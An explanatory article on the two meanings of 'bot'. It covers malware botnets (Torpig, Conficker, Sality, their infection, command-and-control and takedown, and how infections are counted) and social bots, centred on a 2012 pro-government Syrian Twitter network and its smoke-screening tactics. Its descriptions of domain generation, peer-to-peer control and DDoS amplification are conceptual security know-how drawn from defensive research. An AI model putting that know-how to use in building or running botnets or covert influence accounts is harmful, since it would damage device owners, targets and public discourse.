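# Social bots and botnets: automated accounts that act like people, and networks of infected machines

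## What is a botnet, and how did "bot" come to mean two things?

A bot is a program that carries out tasks automatically. The word is short for "robot", and it has different meanings in two fields. In computer security, a bot is a machine that a stranger controls through malicious software, and a botnet is a network of such machines. In social media research, a bot is software that runs an account and posts, replies, follows or shares, sometimes in a way that readers take for a person's. Journalists, legislators and a fair number of researchers use the word for both.

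Suppose a family buys a cheap box that streams television. The box is a small computer with an outdated operating system, and malicious software gets onto it, perhaps through an unpatched flaw. The television works as before, but in the background the box contacts an unfamiliar server, receives an instruction, and joins several thousand other devices in flooding a website with junk requests until the site stops responding. At other times, the person controlling the box may rent out the family's internet connection. None of this involves anyone in the house posting anything or pretending to be someone else.

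Suppose someone opens a social media account under an invented name, adds a photograph and a bio that mentions dogs, and writes a script that posts from the account at 8:15, 12:30 and 19:00 every day. The script runs on a server they rent. Some readers think the account belongs to a real person, and the platform's rules may well forbid it. But nobody has broken into anything, and every computer involved does what its owner wants.

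An account, in this second case, is a registered identity on an online service, with a login and usually a public profile. Anyone who has the login can act through the account. The television box was infected with malware, short for malicious software, which runs on a machine against its owner's interests and usually without the owner's knowledge. The operator is the person or organisation that controls the bots, of either kind. Security writers also use the terms "botmaster" and "botherder".

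### Chat rooms, infected machines, Twitter

In the early 1990s, people mostly encountered bots in chat rooms and games. Internet Relay Chat (IRC) is a system of text chat rooms, called channels. Multi-user dungeons, or MUDs, were text games in which many players explored the same imaginary place by typing commands. A program could connect to either as a person would, because users saw only each other's typed text. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, gives as its first definition of *bot* "An IRC or MUD user who is actually a program". People originally used the full word "robot". Most IRC bots did chores, while some, such as KissServ, only sent cute messages. NickServ kept newcomers from taking nicknames that others had claimed, and MsgServ held messages for users who were offline.

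Julia, a MUD robot that Michael Mauldin wrote at Carnegie Mellon University, was more ambitious. Part of its job was to try to pass as human. Leonard Foner studied it in *What's an Agent, Anyway?* and explains in the section *A prototypical agent* that Julia connected to a game from outside, over the same kind of text connection as a human player, instead of running on the game's server. He thought that trying to pass as human made Julia more useful, even to players who knew it was a program. According to the Jargon File, Julia could keep up the impression for ten or fifteen minutes of conversation in 1990 and 1991. Software that imitates a person is thus as old as the word "bot", though the chores on IRC needed no imitation.

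Eggdrop, which Robey Pointer wrote in December 1993, is the oldest IRC bot still in active development, according to Eggheads, the group that maintains it. Eggheads' *About Eggdrop* attributes the program's creation to repeated fights among users for control of one channel. Eggdrop kept a list of users with authority over the channel, enforced bans and dealt with anyone who flooded the room with text. Several copies could also link up and grant one another an administrator's powers. A June 2002 version of Eggdrop's feature list calls this arrangement a "botnet", which "consists of one or more bots linked together". People ran these bots by choice, but IRC bots still had a mixed reputation. Eggheads warn newcomers that most IRC servers allow only a handful and some forbid them outright, because too many people use them as toys or for destruction.

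The security sense of "bot" follows closely from the IRC sense. An IRC bot is a program that sits in a channel and responds to lines of text. If someone installs such a program on ten thousand computers without their owners' permission, and every copy joins one private channel, whoever types in that channel can command all ten thousand machines. According to *Review of Peer-to-Peer Botnets and Detection Mechanisms* (Khoh, Manickam and Al-Shareeda, 2022), criminals adopted IRC because it was flexible and could scale.

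Botnets existed before the term was widely known. A contributor to the mailing list of NANOG (2007), the North American Network Operators Group, recalled that ten years earlier "almost no one knew what botnets were". The security specialist Gadi Evron (2010) similarly recalled in *Stop Counting Bots* that botnets became a mainstream concern only years after they had become a real threat. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) date the new sense of "bot" to the 2000s, when security researchers began to use the word for a computer that malware had put under remote control.

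Twitter opened in 2006 with a public programming interface that let outside programs read and post, and it encouraged developers to automate. By the early 2010s, computer scientists were noticing many automated accounts, some of which spread spam and links to malware. Some researchers called these accounts bots. Others, mostly from the security community, preferred "sybil", a network security term for one of many false identities controlled by a single party. Later writers described such software as an automated social actor, built to act in a social space much as a person might.

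The word "spambot" illustrates the resulting confusion. Gorwa and Guilbeault find that it can mean an infected computer that sends junk email, a script that searches the web for comment forms to fill with advertisements, or a fake profile on a social network. Only the infected computer belongs to a botnet in the security sense. Statistics about bots can mislead for the same reason. Private firms have estimated that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, and people writing about social media often open with this figure. But the bots it covers are crawlers and similar programs that fetch and index pages and never interact with users on social platforms.

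By 2012 the security sense had settled enough for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, to publish definitions in RFC 6561, *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012). The document is informational, so nobody has to follow it. It is written for internet service providers whose customers have infected machines, and it defines a botnet as "a concerted network of bots capable of acting on instructions generated remotely".

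Nothing in that phrase refers to infection or malice. Both come from the meaning given to "bot". Livingood and colleagues describe some bots, such as those in games and on IRC, as "good", and see no reason for a provider to look for them or warn anyone about them. But they stipulate that every bot in the rest of the document is malicious or potentially malicious, and is on the machine without the user's permission or conscious understanding. "Potentially" covers software that does nothing harmful yet but is waiting for remote instructions. Without this stipulation, Eggdrop's linked copies would meet the definition of a botnet. The security sense of the word therefore depends much more on the lack of the machine owner's consent than on automation.

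### How a malware botnet works

A malware botnet involves at least three parties. The operator controls it. The owner of an infected machine supplies the hardware, electricity and internet connection, normally without knowing. The target receives the attack, spam or fraudulent clicks. *Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2022) adds the computers in between, which take direction from the operator and coordinate the rest. It uses "victim" only for the target, whereas the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, calls infected machines "victim computers". Both usages make sense, because an owner can lose money and personal data to the malware and even face legal trouble for what the machine did to somebody else.

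Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, is a well-documented example of the whole process because a university team took control of it for ten days in early 2009. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues describe their takeover in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*.

A botnet starts with malware infecting machines through unpatched software, weak passwords, malicious websites, or a trick that persuades the user to install it. Torpig's operators tampered with legitimate but vulnerable websites so that a visitor's browser silently fetched attack code from another server. If any of the attacks worked, the machine downloaded an installer for a second piece of malware, Mebroot, which overwrote the part of the disk that a computer reads before its operating system loads. Because Mebroot started that early, most antivirus tools missed it.

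The next step is enrolment, in which the malware contacts the operator, who can't use a newly infected machine without knowing it exists. After the first reboot, Mebroot contacted its own server and downloaded Torpig's modules, which then inserted themselves into web browsers, email programs and other common software. Torpig sent its own server the stolen data and an identifier calculated from the machine's hard disk.

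The third stage is command and control, the channel through which the operator sends instructions and receives data. In the simplest design, all the bots connect to one central server. Early botnets used IRC for this, and later ones used HTTP, the protocol for web browsing, which helped their traffic blend in. A central server is easy to build and lets the operator command every machine at once, but if defenders identify it and switch it off, the operator loses control of the whole network.

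Torpig's programmers partly protected the botnet against shutdowns by having each bot use the current date to calculate a list of internet domains to try. The list began with a name that changed every week, followed by one that changed every day and then a few fixed fallbacks. If defenders shut down one domain, the operators could register the next. But anyone who worked out the calculation could register future names first, and Stone-Gross and colleagues bought three weeks' worth of .com and .net names in advance. The programmers of Conficker, another piece of malware from that period, made this more expensive by generating 50,000 names a day. Buying them all would have cost a defender between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year.

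In peer-to-peer control, each infected machine keeps a list of others and passes instructions along to them, so any machine can act as client or server. Orders take longer to spread, but there is no central server for defenders to take down. Some operators combine methods. Glassworm, which infected software developers' computers through doctored code packages, had four control channels: a blockchain, the BitTorrent file-sharing network, Google Calendar and ordinary rented servers. CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infections, had to disrupt all four at once in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026).

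The operator then puts the network to use. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve real users. According to Hackread's *Global Police Strike Dismantles Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid, and Mossad Botnet Networks* (2026), four botnets had together compromised more than three million devices by March 2026, and at their peak could send 30 terabits of data a second. Spam botnets such as Rustock could send billions of emails a day. Other operators make money by having the infected machines click on advertisements, or steal directly from the machines' owners. In ten days, Torpig's bots sent back the login details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions.

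Many operators also sell access. Every copy of Torpig carried one of twelve labels, though copies with different labels behaved the same way. Stone-Gross and colleagues concluded that the labels most likely stood for different customers, who each paid for a share of the stolen data. They could not confirm this, but the labels had no other obvious purpose.

The last stage is maintenance. Owners clean or replace their machines and defenders block servers, so the operator has to keep recruiting new bots and updating the malware on the old ones. Mebroot checked for updates every two hours. On 4 February 2009, its operators used that channel to send out a new version of Torpig that calculated domains differently, which ended the researchers' ten days of control.

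### Why Sality lasted 23 years

Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet first observed in 2003, is the best recent test of how much protection a botnet gets from having no central server. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with the FBI, Shadowserver and European police forces, cut Sality's machines off from their operator. The authorities announced the operation the next day. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) gives the technical account.

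Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, which then travelled between computers on shared drives and removable disks, so new infections kept appearing without any effort by the operator. Each infected machine held a limited list of "super peers", other infected machines that anyone on the internet could reach directly. Instructions passed from peer to peer, mostly as lists of web addresses from which to download further malware. Every 40 minutes each bot checked whether its listed peers still responded. It raised the reputation of those that did and eventually removed the rest from its list.

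This kind of network is hard to attack by ordinary means. There is no control server to unplug and no single domain for a registrar to suspend, and if police seize a few super peers, the lists refill with others. A defender also couldn't join the network and tell the bots to delete themselves, because every copy of Sality contained a public key and used it to check the signature on anything it received to run. Only the operator had the private key needed to produce those signatures.

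Sality's programmers had protected the instructions but left the membership open. Any publicly reachable machine that answered correctly in Sality's protocol counted as a peer, without proving its identity. CrowdStrike used the routine check of the peer lists to remove legitimate super peers and put its own machines in their place. Security specialists call such machines sinkholes because they receive the bots' messages but pass on no orders. Bots behind home routers or company firewalls can't receive connections from outside, so CrowdStrike waited for them to make contact and then emptied their peer lists. The operator could not repair the flaw without splitting the botnet in two, because a new version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the same program files.

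This makes it a little puzzling that Sality survived so long. The flaw had been there from the beginning, and outsiders had known for years that they could get into the network, since Symantec, a security company, had much earlier written a rogue client that joined and crawled it. Defenders had also used the same kind of technique against two other peer-to-peer botnets, GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. Peer-to-peer design explains why a takedown needed careful engineering and the cooperation of several countries, but it doesn't fully explain why Sality lasted 23 years.

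Low priority probably explains some of the rest. Kepner and colleagues complain that governments pay little attention to botnets that aren't engaged in major fraud or wiretapping, and Sality seems to have made only modest sums. Its main payload in the last eight years replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least 12.1 million roubles, about $150,000. The operator occasionally used the botnet for other purposes. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sality's machines attacked a forum where people were discussing the fighting around Kharkiv.

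Officials have not named anyone, though The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* mentions suspected Russian operators. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports CrowdStrike's view that the network cannot be recovered. CrowdStrike is judging its own work, but the logic holds up, since a bot with no genuine peers on its list cannot reconnect to its operator. However, malware that Sality had already installed on infected computers keeps running until somebody removes it.

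### Finding botnets and counting them

Internet providers are well placed to notice infected machines because the traffic passes through their networks. A home computer that suddenly sends thousands of emails is suspicious, and so is one whose address appears on another provider's list of spam sources. Livingood and colleagues advise providers to combine several such signs before concluding that a machine is infected. They acknowledge that a bot can do damage while the provider seeks certainty, but that too many false alarms would make customers lose trust in the provider. When the evidence is uncertain, they favor telling the customer.

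Botnets can also be detected through their control channel. Infected machines tend to message their controllers at regular intervals, which is called beaconing, and the timing stands out even when the messages are encrypted. Kepner and colleagues describe a recurring spike in anonymised traffic records in which a changing set of 75 sources exchanged traffic with 10 others, a pattern typical of command and control. Peer-to-peer botnets are harder to detect this way because their traffic can look much like legitimate file sharing.

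Defenders can also study a botnet from within. They may run a captured sample of the malware in a sealed environment and watch what it receives, but this shows them only one bot, while taking over the control server lets them see all of them. When Stone-Gross and colleagues took over Torpig's control server, they replied to each bot with only an acknowledgement and never sent new settings, for fear of changing the malware's behaviour on a machine such as a hospital server.

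The Torpig takeover also gave an unusually clear measure of how inaccurate the common way of counting infected machines can be. Researchers typically count IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections on the internet, because for most botnets they have nothing else to count. Over the ten days, 1,247,642 different addresses contacted the Torpig server. From the identifiers the bots sent, the team worked out that these addresses belonged to about 182,800 machines.

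Most of the gap arises because internet providers keep giving their customers new addresses. One infected machine went through 694 of them in ten days. This practice varies by country, so counting addresses distorts comparisons. Italy and Germany had the most infected addresses, but the United States had the most infected machines. It had 54,627 to Germany's 24,413, even though Germany showed twice as many addresses. Address counts can also be too low, because machines in one home or office often share a single public address. The team found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 addresses.

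Researchers have tried to get around this by counting over short windows, or by counting only addresses that are active at the same moment. In *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023), Böck, Levin and colleagues tested these methods on a known number of small measuring devices that volunteers plug into their home networks. Counting distinct addresses overstated the number of devices by 14 per cent over one day and by a factor of about five over 28 days. Counting simultaneous addresses, network by network, was accurate to within 3 per cent over the same period. But those devices are nearly always on, unlike infected machines. When the researchers simulated detecting each device in only 30 per cent of the hours, the simultaneous count for a single day fell to 42 per cent of the true number.

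Their own method corrects for how long each network lets a customer keep an address. If an address lasts for a time $d$ and the observation lasts for a time $T$, a machine that is always on will show $(T+d)/d$ addresses on average. With daily changes and a week of observation that makes eight. It is eight and not seven because the week usually begins partway through one assignment and ends partway through another. So 800 addresses from such a network suggest about 100 machines. In general the estimate is

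$$\text{machines} \approx A \cdot \frac{d}{d+T}$$

for $A$ observed addresses, averaged over the durations typical of each network and then summed over all networks. In the simulation with 30 per cent coverage this gave 95 per cent of the true number for a single day. The method has blind spots of its own. It can't see several bots behind one address, and it undercounts when machines come and go: seven computers that each spend one day in the botnet look the same as one computer that spends a week there.

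Even with a perfect method, researchers would have to decide what to count. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) blamed contradictory figures on the lack of an agreed definition of "size". In the section *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?* they distinguish a botnet's footprint, the number of machines infected at any point in its lifetime, from its live population, the number connected to the control channel at the same time. The footprint keeps growing even if owners clean their machines as fast as new ones are infected. It is the figure to use for the number of people affected, but what the operator can do at a given moment depends on the live population.

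The FBI obtained a database from the operators of Qakbot, another botnet, that listed more than 700,000 infections between July 2019 and August 2023, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023). That figure is the botnet's footprint, the total recorded over the whole period, and not the number of machines it controlled on the day of the takedown.

The published figures for Sality mix all these quantities. CrowdStrike gives over 15,000 infected machines in connection with the takedown. Europol, the EU's police agency, gives up to one million at the peak and more than 11 million unique IP addresses to date, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Kapko, writing the same day, says Sality infected "more than 11 million devices". Torpig averaged almost seven addresses per machine in ten days,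 and Sality had 23 years to collect them, so the true number of devices is almost certainly far below 11 million.

In an old crawl of the Sality botnet, Symantec's rogue client collected about 12,000 addresses in two days. Machines behind routers never appear in Sality's lists, so Symantec multiplied by ten, an educated guess, to estimate a total of around 100,000. In the Torpig botnet, roughly four in five machines sat behind a router, firewall or similar barrier, which would suggest multiplying by five.

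Some of the inflation is deliberate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, warned in 2011 that there is "a lot of incentive to exaggerate", in the words of eWeek's report on its study. Evron had seen a claim of more than 100 million bots on the internet and thought the number irrelevant even if true. That is partly right, because the damage a botnet does depends only loosely on its size. The contributor to the NANOG list believed that an attack on VeriSign, the company that runs the .com domain, had needed only 200 bots. The attackers had used amplification, in which each bot sends small requests to name servers, the machines that translate web addresses into IP addresses. The requests carry the target's address as a forged return address, so the servers send their much larger replies to the target.

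## What does it mean to call a social bot an automated social actor?

In computer security, a bot is a machine that a stranger has infected. Researchers who study automated accounts needed a different definition, and an influential one comes from Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2015). *Dissecting a Social Botnet* describes a social bot as an automated social actor, a program designed to behave among people in ways "similar to how a person might act". Examples include a program that gathers news from websites and reposts it on Twitter, and a conversational program built to convince people that it is human.

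They contrast this with the popular press's use of "botnet" to mean a set of physical computers that a virus has opened to remote control. They call the distinction subtle, but it is quite large. An infected bot is a machine that stops being a bot once its owner removes the virus, while an automated social actor is a program that its operator can move to another server without readers noticing. Somebody built the program for its task, and it need not take over anyone's computer, so any harm a social bot does must come from what it does among people.

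Abokhodair and colleagues accept this consequence, and think that what bots do is good or bad depending on the social context and on how they act in it. One bot might disrupt a discussion, while another explains a community's customs to newcomers. They single out one danger, which is software that passes as a person or an organisation to promote an ideology and create a false impression of consensus. But only some automated social actors pass as people or organisations, and the definition doesn't require it.

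The phrase "social space" excludes some bots, such as a search engine's crawler, which is not a social actor. The definition also covers bots outside social media, because it doesn't require an account. Abokhodair and colleagues include the computer-controlled shopkeepers, bards and townspeople in MUDs, and they consider their concept closer to the early bots of IRC and MUDs than to infected machines.

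They nevertheless keep the word "botnet" for social bots that act together. In their view, computer-run characters in the online game World of Warcraft form a very simple botnet because they often share information with one another. A social botnet in this sense resembles Eggdrop's linked copies, since its members coordinate and no machine needs to be infected.

Gorwa and Guilbeault recommend asking separately how a bot's technology works, what it can do, and how people use it. The term "automated social actor" mostly describes what a bot does, and doesn't specify how the software works or what the operator wants.

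### A network in the Syrian war

Abokhodair and colleagues developed the concept alongside a case study of Twitter accounts that posted about the Syrian civil war in 2012. Automated accounts had already been a nuisance on Twitter for a year. People following the protests against Bashar al-Assad's government searched for #Syria, a hashtag, which is a label that lets users find posts by topic. In April 2011 Global Voices (2011) identified at least seven accounts that looped through fixed sets of tweets under that hashtag every two to five minutes. Two posted photographs of Syria, and two posted football results going back to the 2003–04 season. Another pretended to be a person and sent threats to supporters of the protests. After users complained, Twitter left the accounts running but hid their tweets from searches for #Syria.

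Abokhodair and colleagues found the larger network of 2012 while looking for something else. In April 2012 they began collecting tweets in English or Arabic that mentioned Syria or one of five Syrian cities, and gathered between 150,000 and 500,000 a day. To see which tweets drew attention, they mapped who retweeted (reposted) whom around events such as the Houla massacre of May 2012. The same clusters of accounts kept reappearing in these maps.

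The researchers then looked at 20 accounts that posted in high volume. Seventeen of these had gone silent at the same moment, about 6:30 UTC on 20 November 2012, because Twitter had suspended them. In their last tweets, all 17 had been retweeting the same news aggregator account, which the researchers gave the pseudonym @GB1. They traced the retweets back in time from these accounts and found a network of 130 usernames.

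Of the 130, they classed 115 as core accounts and 15 as peripheral. A typical core account posted 1,641 tweets a week, or about one every six minutes around the clock. Nearly half of its tweets were retweets of other accounts in the network, which made up 99 per cent of all its retweets. @GB1 was a special kind of core account that the researchers call the generator. It wrote more than 2,000 original tweets a week, seldom retweeted anyone, and supplied much of what the others repeated. The peripheral accounts posted about 11 tweets a week and rarely retweeted the rest of the network.

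The operator seems to have needed practice, as the 43 accounts that appeared in the first 11 weeks typically lasted only two weeks. @GB1 started posting in week 14, and from then on the typical account lasted 28 weeks. Every tweet from @GB1 ended with a hashtag of three random letters, such as #wqz. This was possibly an identification code, but the researchers could not work out its purpose. The network grew from two active core accounts in week 1 to 64 in week 28, when the typical core account tweeted once every 1.8 minutes. Twitter suspended the network in week 33. Abokhodair and colleagues also say it was active for 35 weeks, perhaps because some peripheral accounts kept posting after the suspension.

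Nobody has established who ran this network. Abokhodair, Woolley and colleagues (2015), in *Architecture For Understanding The Automated Imaginary*, attribute bot accounts in the Syrian war to programmers employed by Syrian intelligence. Their source is a newspaper article from April 2011, a year before the first tweet in the study, so it can't show who the operator was.

### What the accounts posted

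To find out how the network's tweets differed from other people's, the researchers drew random samples of about 1,000 tweets each from the network, from other users writing in Arabic, and from users writing in English. They left out retweets and sorted the rest into a dozen categories, of which these five matter most:

| Category | Network | Arabic users | English users |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 52.6% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
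| Opinion | 12.4% | 45.3% | 25.8% |
| Other (not clearly about the war) | 31.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Spam or phishing | 1.3% | 1.0% | 24.9% |
| Testimonial (personal experience of the war) | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% |

Ordinary Arabic-speaking users argued, prayed, joked and cursed the government. The network mostly passed on headlines. Many of these linked to three websites connected to SANA, the Syrian state news agency, while ordinary users linked to a wide range of outlets, including Al-Jazeera and the BBC. The network's news tweets also frequently called the armed opposition terrorists.

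These percentages depend on people sorting tweets consistently. The researchers checked this by having two coders classify the same 120 English tweets and calculating Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tweets on which the coders agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.64. If both coders used the categories in about the proportions of the English sample, they would agree on 27 per cent of tweets by chance, so this kappa means that they agreed on about 74 per cent. Kappa was higher for News (0.74) and lower for Opinion (0.50) and Other (0.49), unfortunately the two categories in which the network differed most from Arabic users.

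The check also covered only the English tweets, because the team had trouble finding a second fluent Arabic speaker. One person coded all the Arabic tweets, from both the network and ordinary users, and could take the username into account. This is a weakness, because a coder who knows which tweets come from a suspected bot may read them differently. Still, it would take a lot of bias to turn equal shares of opinion into 12 and 45 per cent, and the same coder's habits would have affected both samples.

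Abokhodair and colleagues measured the network's reach by listing the 100 most retweeted tweets in each week. The lists included 181 tweets from the network, taking about 5 per cent of the places, but none in roughly the first third of the period. One tweet reached fourth place in week 29 with 1,041 retweets, all from the network's own accounts.

The ranking mostly shows how much the network retweeted itself. Accounts that probably belonged to real people retweeted only 15 of the 181 tweets, and they favoured opinion, the category in which the network was least like them. One of these opinion tweets mocked Arab activists, and 237 human accounts retweeted it. The researchers compare this with "1043 bot accounts", but the network had only 130 accounts, so the figure probably counts retweets. The ranking may understate the network's influence on Arabic speakers, because it mixed English tweets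 with Arabic ones. The study has no evidence on whether people searching for news of the war gave up or read something else.

### Misdirection, smoke screening and astroturfing

Abokhodair and colleagues took the "Other" tweets as a sign that the network was drawing attention away from the war. They distinguish two methods. In misdirection, the accounts get people to look somewhere else. For example, the network added #Syria to tweets about Hurricane Sandy's approach to New York and unrest in Bahrain. In smoke screening, the accounts post so much other material about Syria that it hides what people are posting about the war. For example, the network announced 13,500 jobs in a youth employment programme and 25 short films that a state cinema body planned to produce. About 59 per cent of the "Other" tweets had an international context and 41 per cent a local one, so misdirection made up roughly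 19 per cent of the network's original tweets and smoke screening 13 per cent.

The distinction between smoke screening and misdirection is less clear than these examples suggest. Abokhodair and colleagues sort the tweets by subject, but they also explain smoke screening by volume, as posting enough unrelated content to hide the real content. By that standard, a thousand tweets about Hurricane Sandy are also a smoke screen. In *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) keep only the difference in subject, and treat misdirection as a further step of smoke screening in which the tweets don't refer to the topic at all.

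Both tactics differ from astroturfing, in which many accounts push one view of a disputed question to fake grassroots support. To suggest that thousands of Syrians support the government, an astroturfing campaign needs accounts that readers will take for thousands of Syrians. Burying reports of a massacre takes only a large number of tweets, which can come from accounts that nobody would mistake for people. This probably explains why the network's operator put so little work into disguising them.

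*Life never matters in the DEMOCRATS MIND* (2018), a study of social bots after the mass shooting in Parkland, Florida, compares smoke screening with a tactic it calls drawing false equivalences. In this tactic, bots used gun-control hashtags to equate mass shootings with other contentious issues, such as abortion. Most of the bot retweets in the study were simpler bait, such as attacks on key figures in the events.

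Calling a flood of irrelevant tweets a tactic is a claim about intent, and it is easy to get wrong. In November 2022, people who searched Twitter for news of protests in Chinese cities found mostly commercial spam and adult content, and several analysts suspected the Chinese government. Stanford FSI's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* found that such spam was already common before the protests. Twitter also took days to remove spam, so the most recent days always looked the worst, which explained part of the apparent surge. By the time of a repeat search on 8 December, the 28 November peak had shrunk by almost half. The spam did hide news of the protests, but there was no sign that anyone intended it to.

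The evidence in the Syrian case is much stronger. The accounts retweeted each other almost exclusively, sent readers to pro-government sites and attacked the opposition, so this was very likely a political operation. It is less clear that tweeting about Hurricane Sandy was part of a plan. @GB1 aggregated news, and a program that reposted every headline from a pro-government website with #Syria attached would produce much the same mix of war reports, foreign news and job announcements. The network's most retweeted tweets also had roughly the same mix of topics as its tweets in general, which suggests that the core accounts amplified whatever they received. The operators may well have aimed to flood the hashtag with whatever the news feed supplied.

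### Does the network fit the definition?

Abokhodair and colleagues conclude that the network made no effort to mimic human behaviour. Its mix of topics was unlike a person's, it expressed few opinions and no personal experiences, and it tweeted faster than any person could sustain. This finding fits poorly with definitions of a social bot that include acting in ways "similar to how a person might".

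One solution is to read "similar" loosely. People on Twitter post and retweet, and so did these accounts, however clumsily. The researchers must mean something like this, because they count simple programs that repost news, such as @GB1, as automated social actors. If "similar" required posting in a human manner or passing for a person, the network they named the Syrian social botnet would contain hardly any social bots. Stieglitz and colleagues, however, take the definition to mean that social bots imitate people. Abokhodair and McDonald moved toward this view later in 2015, in a paper with Woolley that describes social bots as programs "designed to appear as human users".

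In *Five Incidents, One Theme*, Verkamp and Gupta examined five floods of political spam on Twitter from 2011 and 2012, one of them Syrian, and reported that spammers were learning to mimic human activity closely. The incidents varied so much that the researchers found it hard to generalise, but in all five, the accounts had automatically generated names and were registered in blocks.

The 15 peripheral accounts may not have been bots. They tweeted occasionally, rarely retweeted the network, and carried on in week 20, when all the core accounts stopped. Abokhodair and colleagues think they may well have belonged to real people who retweeted one or more of the network's tweets without knowing what it was. The researchers still call these accounts bots, because they couldn't verify that a person was behind each one. But their definition is about software, and there is almost no evidence that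 software ran these accounts. The 15 were included because the researchers found the network by following retweets backwards, which catches anyone who ever retweeted one of its tweets. Abokhodair and colleagues warn that searching broadly for a botnet's accounts will catch real users. A better count of the accounts that meet their definition is 115.

Even for those 115 accounts, nobody outside the operation saw any code. The researchers inferred automation from the accounts' posting rate, their shared silence in week 20, and their closed circle of retweets. This evidence is convincing for accounts that tweeted every couple of minutes for months, but it would be much less so for a slower, more carefully run network.

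### Is 35 weeks a long life?

Abokhodair and colleagues call the Syrian network exceptionally long-lived, comparing it with 192 IRC-controlled malware botnets in another study, which lasted 47 days on average. The Syrian network lasted about five times as long, and they suggest that tweeting in Arabic may have helped it escape notice.

The comparison is weak because the 47-day average covers only botnets that shut down during a measurement period of about three months. It leaves out the 84 per cent of control servers that were still up at the end, which probably lasted longer. A study that short could not have recorded a lifetime of 35 weeks.

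The two figures also measure different kinds of survival. A malware botnet of that era stopped working when its control server went offline, and its operator had to contend with internet providers, rival criminals and owners who cleaned their machines. The Syrian network depended on Twitter, which could suspend every core account at once and eventually did, so its lifetime largely reflects how long Twitter took to notice or act. It is also a single network, which researchers found because it had grown large enough to stand out in a map of retweets. The number of smaller networks that Twitter had removed within days is unknown. Sality's 23-year lifetime shows that an average from 2006 is a poor guide to how long malware botnets can last.

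### What the concept gains, and what it leaves vague

The definition includes bots that people want. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, also treat bots as social actors and not just tools. They studied 3,389 accounts on the discussion site Reddit that users had identified as bots and rated by replying "good bot" or "bad bot" to their posts. They grouped the accounts by when, where and how they posted into 18 types, including moderators, utilities, gaming bots and political bots. The types overlap a good deal, scoring 0.245 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly the groups separate. But the bots do fill a range of roles. Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015, and it does a job that human moderators also do.

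A study whose definition of a bot included malice would have missed all of these accounts. The Reddit data have the opposite bias and consist mostly of helpful bots, because covert ones tend to delete their accounts before they collect the ten votes that Sun and colleagues required.

The concept also leads researchers to study how bots affect the people around them, and the effects they find can be modest. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave small awards to Reddit users for their posts. The awards came either from an account that looked like an ordinary person's or from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The accompanying message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Including a control group that received nothing, the experiment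 had nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

Recipients were more likely to write back to the apparent human. Otherwise the awards did very little, and nobody posted more because of them. People who won the bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than the control group (p = 0.009 for the total length of their writing). Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but didn't, so this result deserves some suspicion. They had eight kinds of award to compare with the control group, and multiplying the p-value by eight gives 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

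The experiment also bears on the definition, because the researchers operated both accounts and varied only how they presented them. People's replies changed because they believed they were dealing with a bot. An older idea in psychology, "computers as social actors", is that people often respond to machines as they would to other people, for instance by being polite to them. In that tradition, a machine becomes a social actor through the way people treat it, whereas for Abokhodair and colleagues, software is a social actor because of how someone designed it. People's treatment of an account may not match its design, since they may ignore a carefully designed bot or thank a person they have mistaken for one.

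Design is also hard to see from outside. Researchers normally have little more than an account's posts, so in practice they have to judge whether it behaves like a person, and the definition doesn't specify in which respects or how closely. Almost any account that posts resembles a person in some way. This vagueness does little harm when describing the kinds of accounts in an online community, but it is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether a particular account is a bot.

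Calling a bot an automated social actor also leaves open whether it is good or bad. Abokhodair and colleagues remark that disabling a botnet that supports the community may be a bad idea, but a civil war has more than one community. Under the 2011 Global Voices article, a reader described the account @SyRevoSlogans as a "counter bot" already in use against the government's spam. The same software could flood a hashtag for either side. Supporters of the uprising would presumably have judged the two floods differently, and calling both bots automated social actors would give them no reason to change their minds.

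It is unclear what counts as the actor. The definition covers software, the tables give posting rates for accounts, and Abokhodair and colleagues use "this ASA" (automated social actor) in their discussion to mean the whole network. The core accounts stopped posting at the same time and repeated the same feed, so a single program may have run all 115 of them. If so, the Syrian network was one automated social actor with 115 accounts.

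## Must a social bot imitate a person, or is automation enough?

The Syrian network posted automatically but barely pretended to be human, so whether its accounts were social bots depends on whether a social bot must imitate a person or only be automated. Researchers have never settled this, and *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, still finds no clear definition of "bot".

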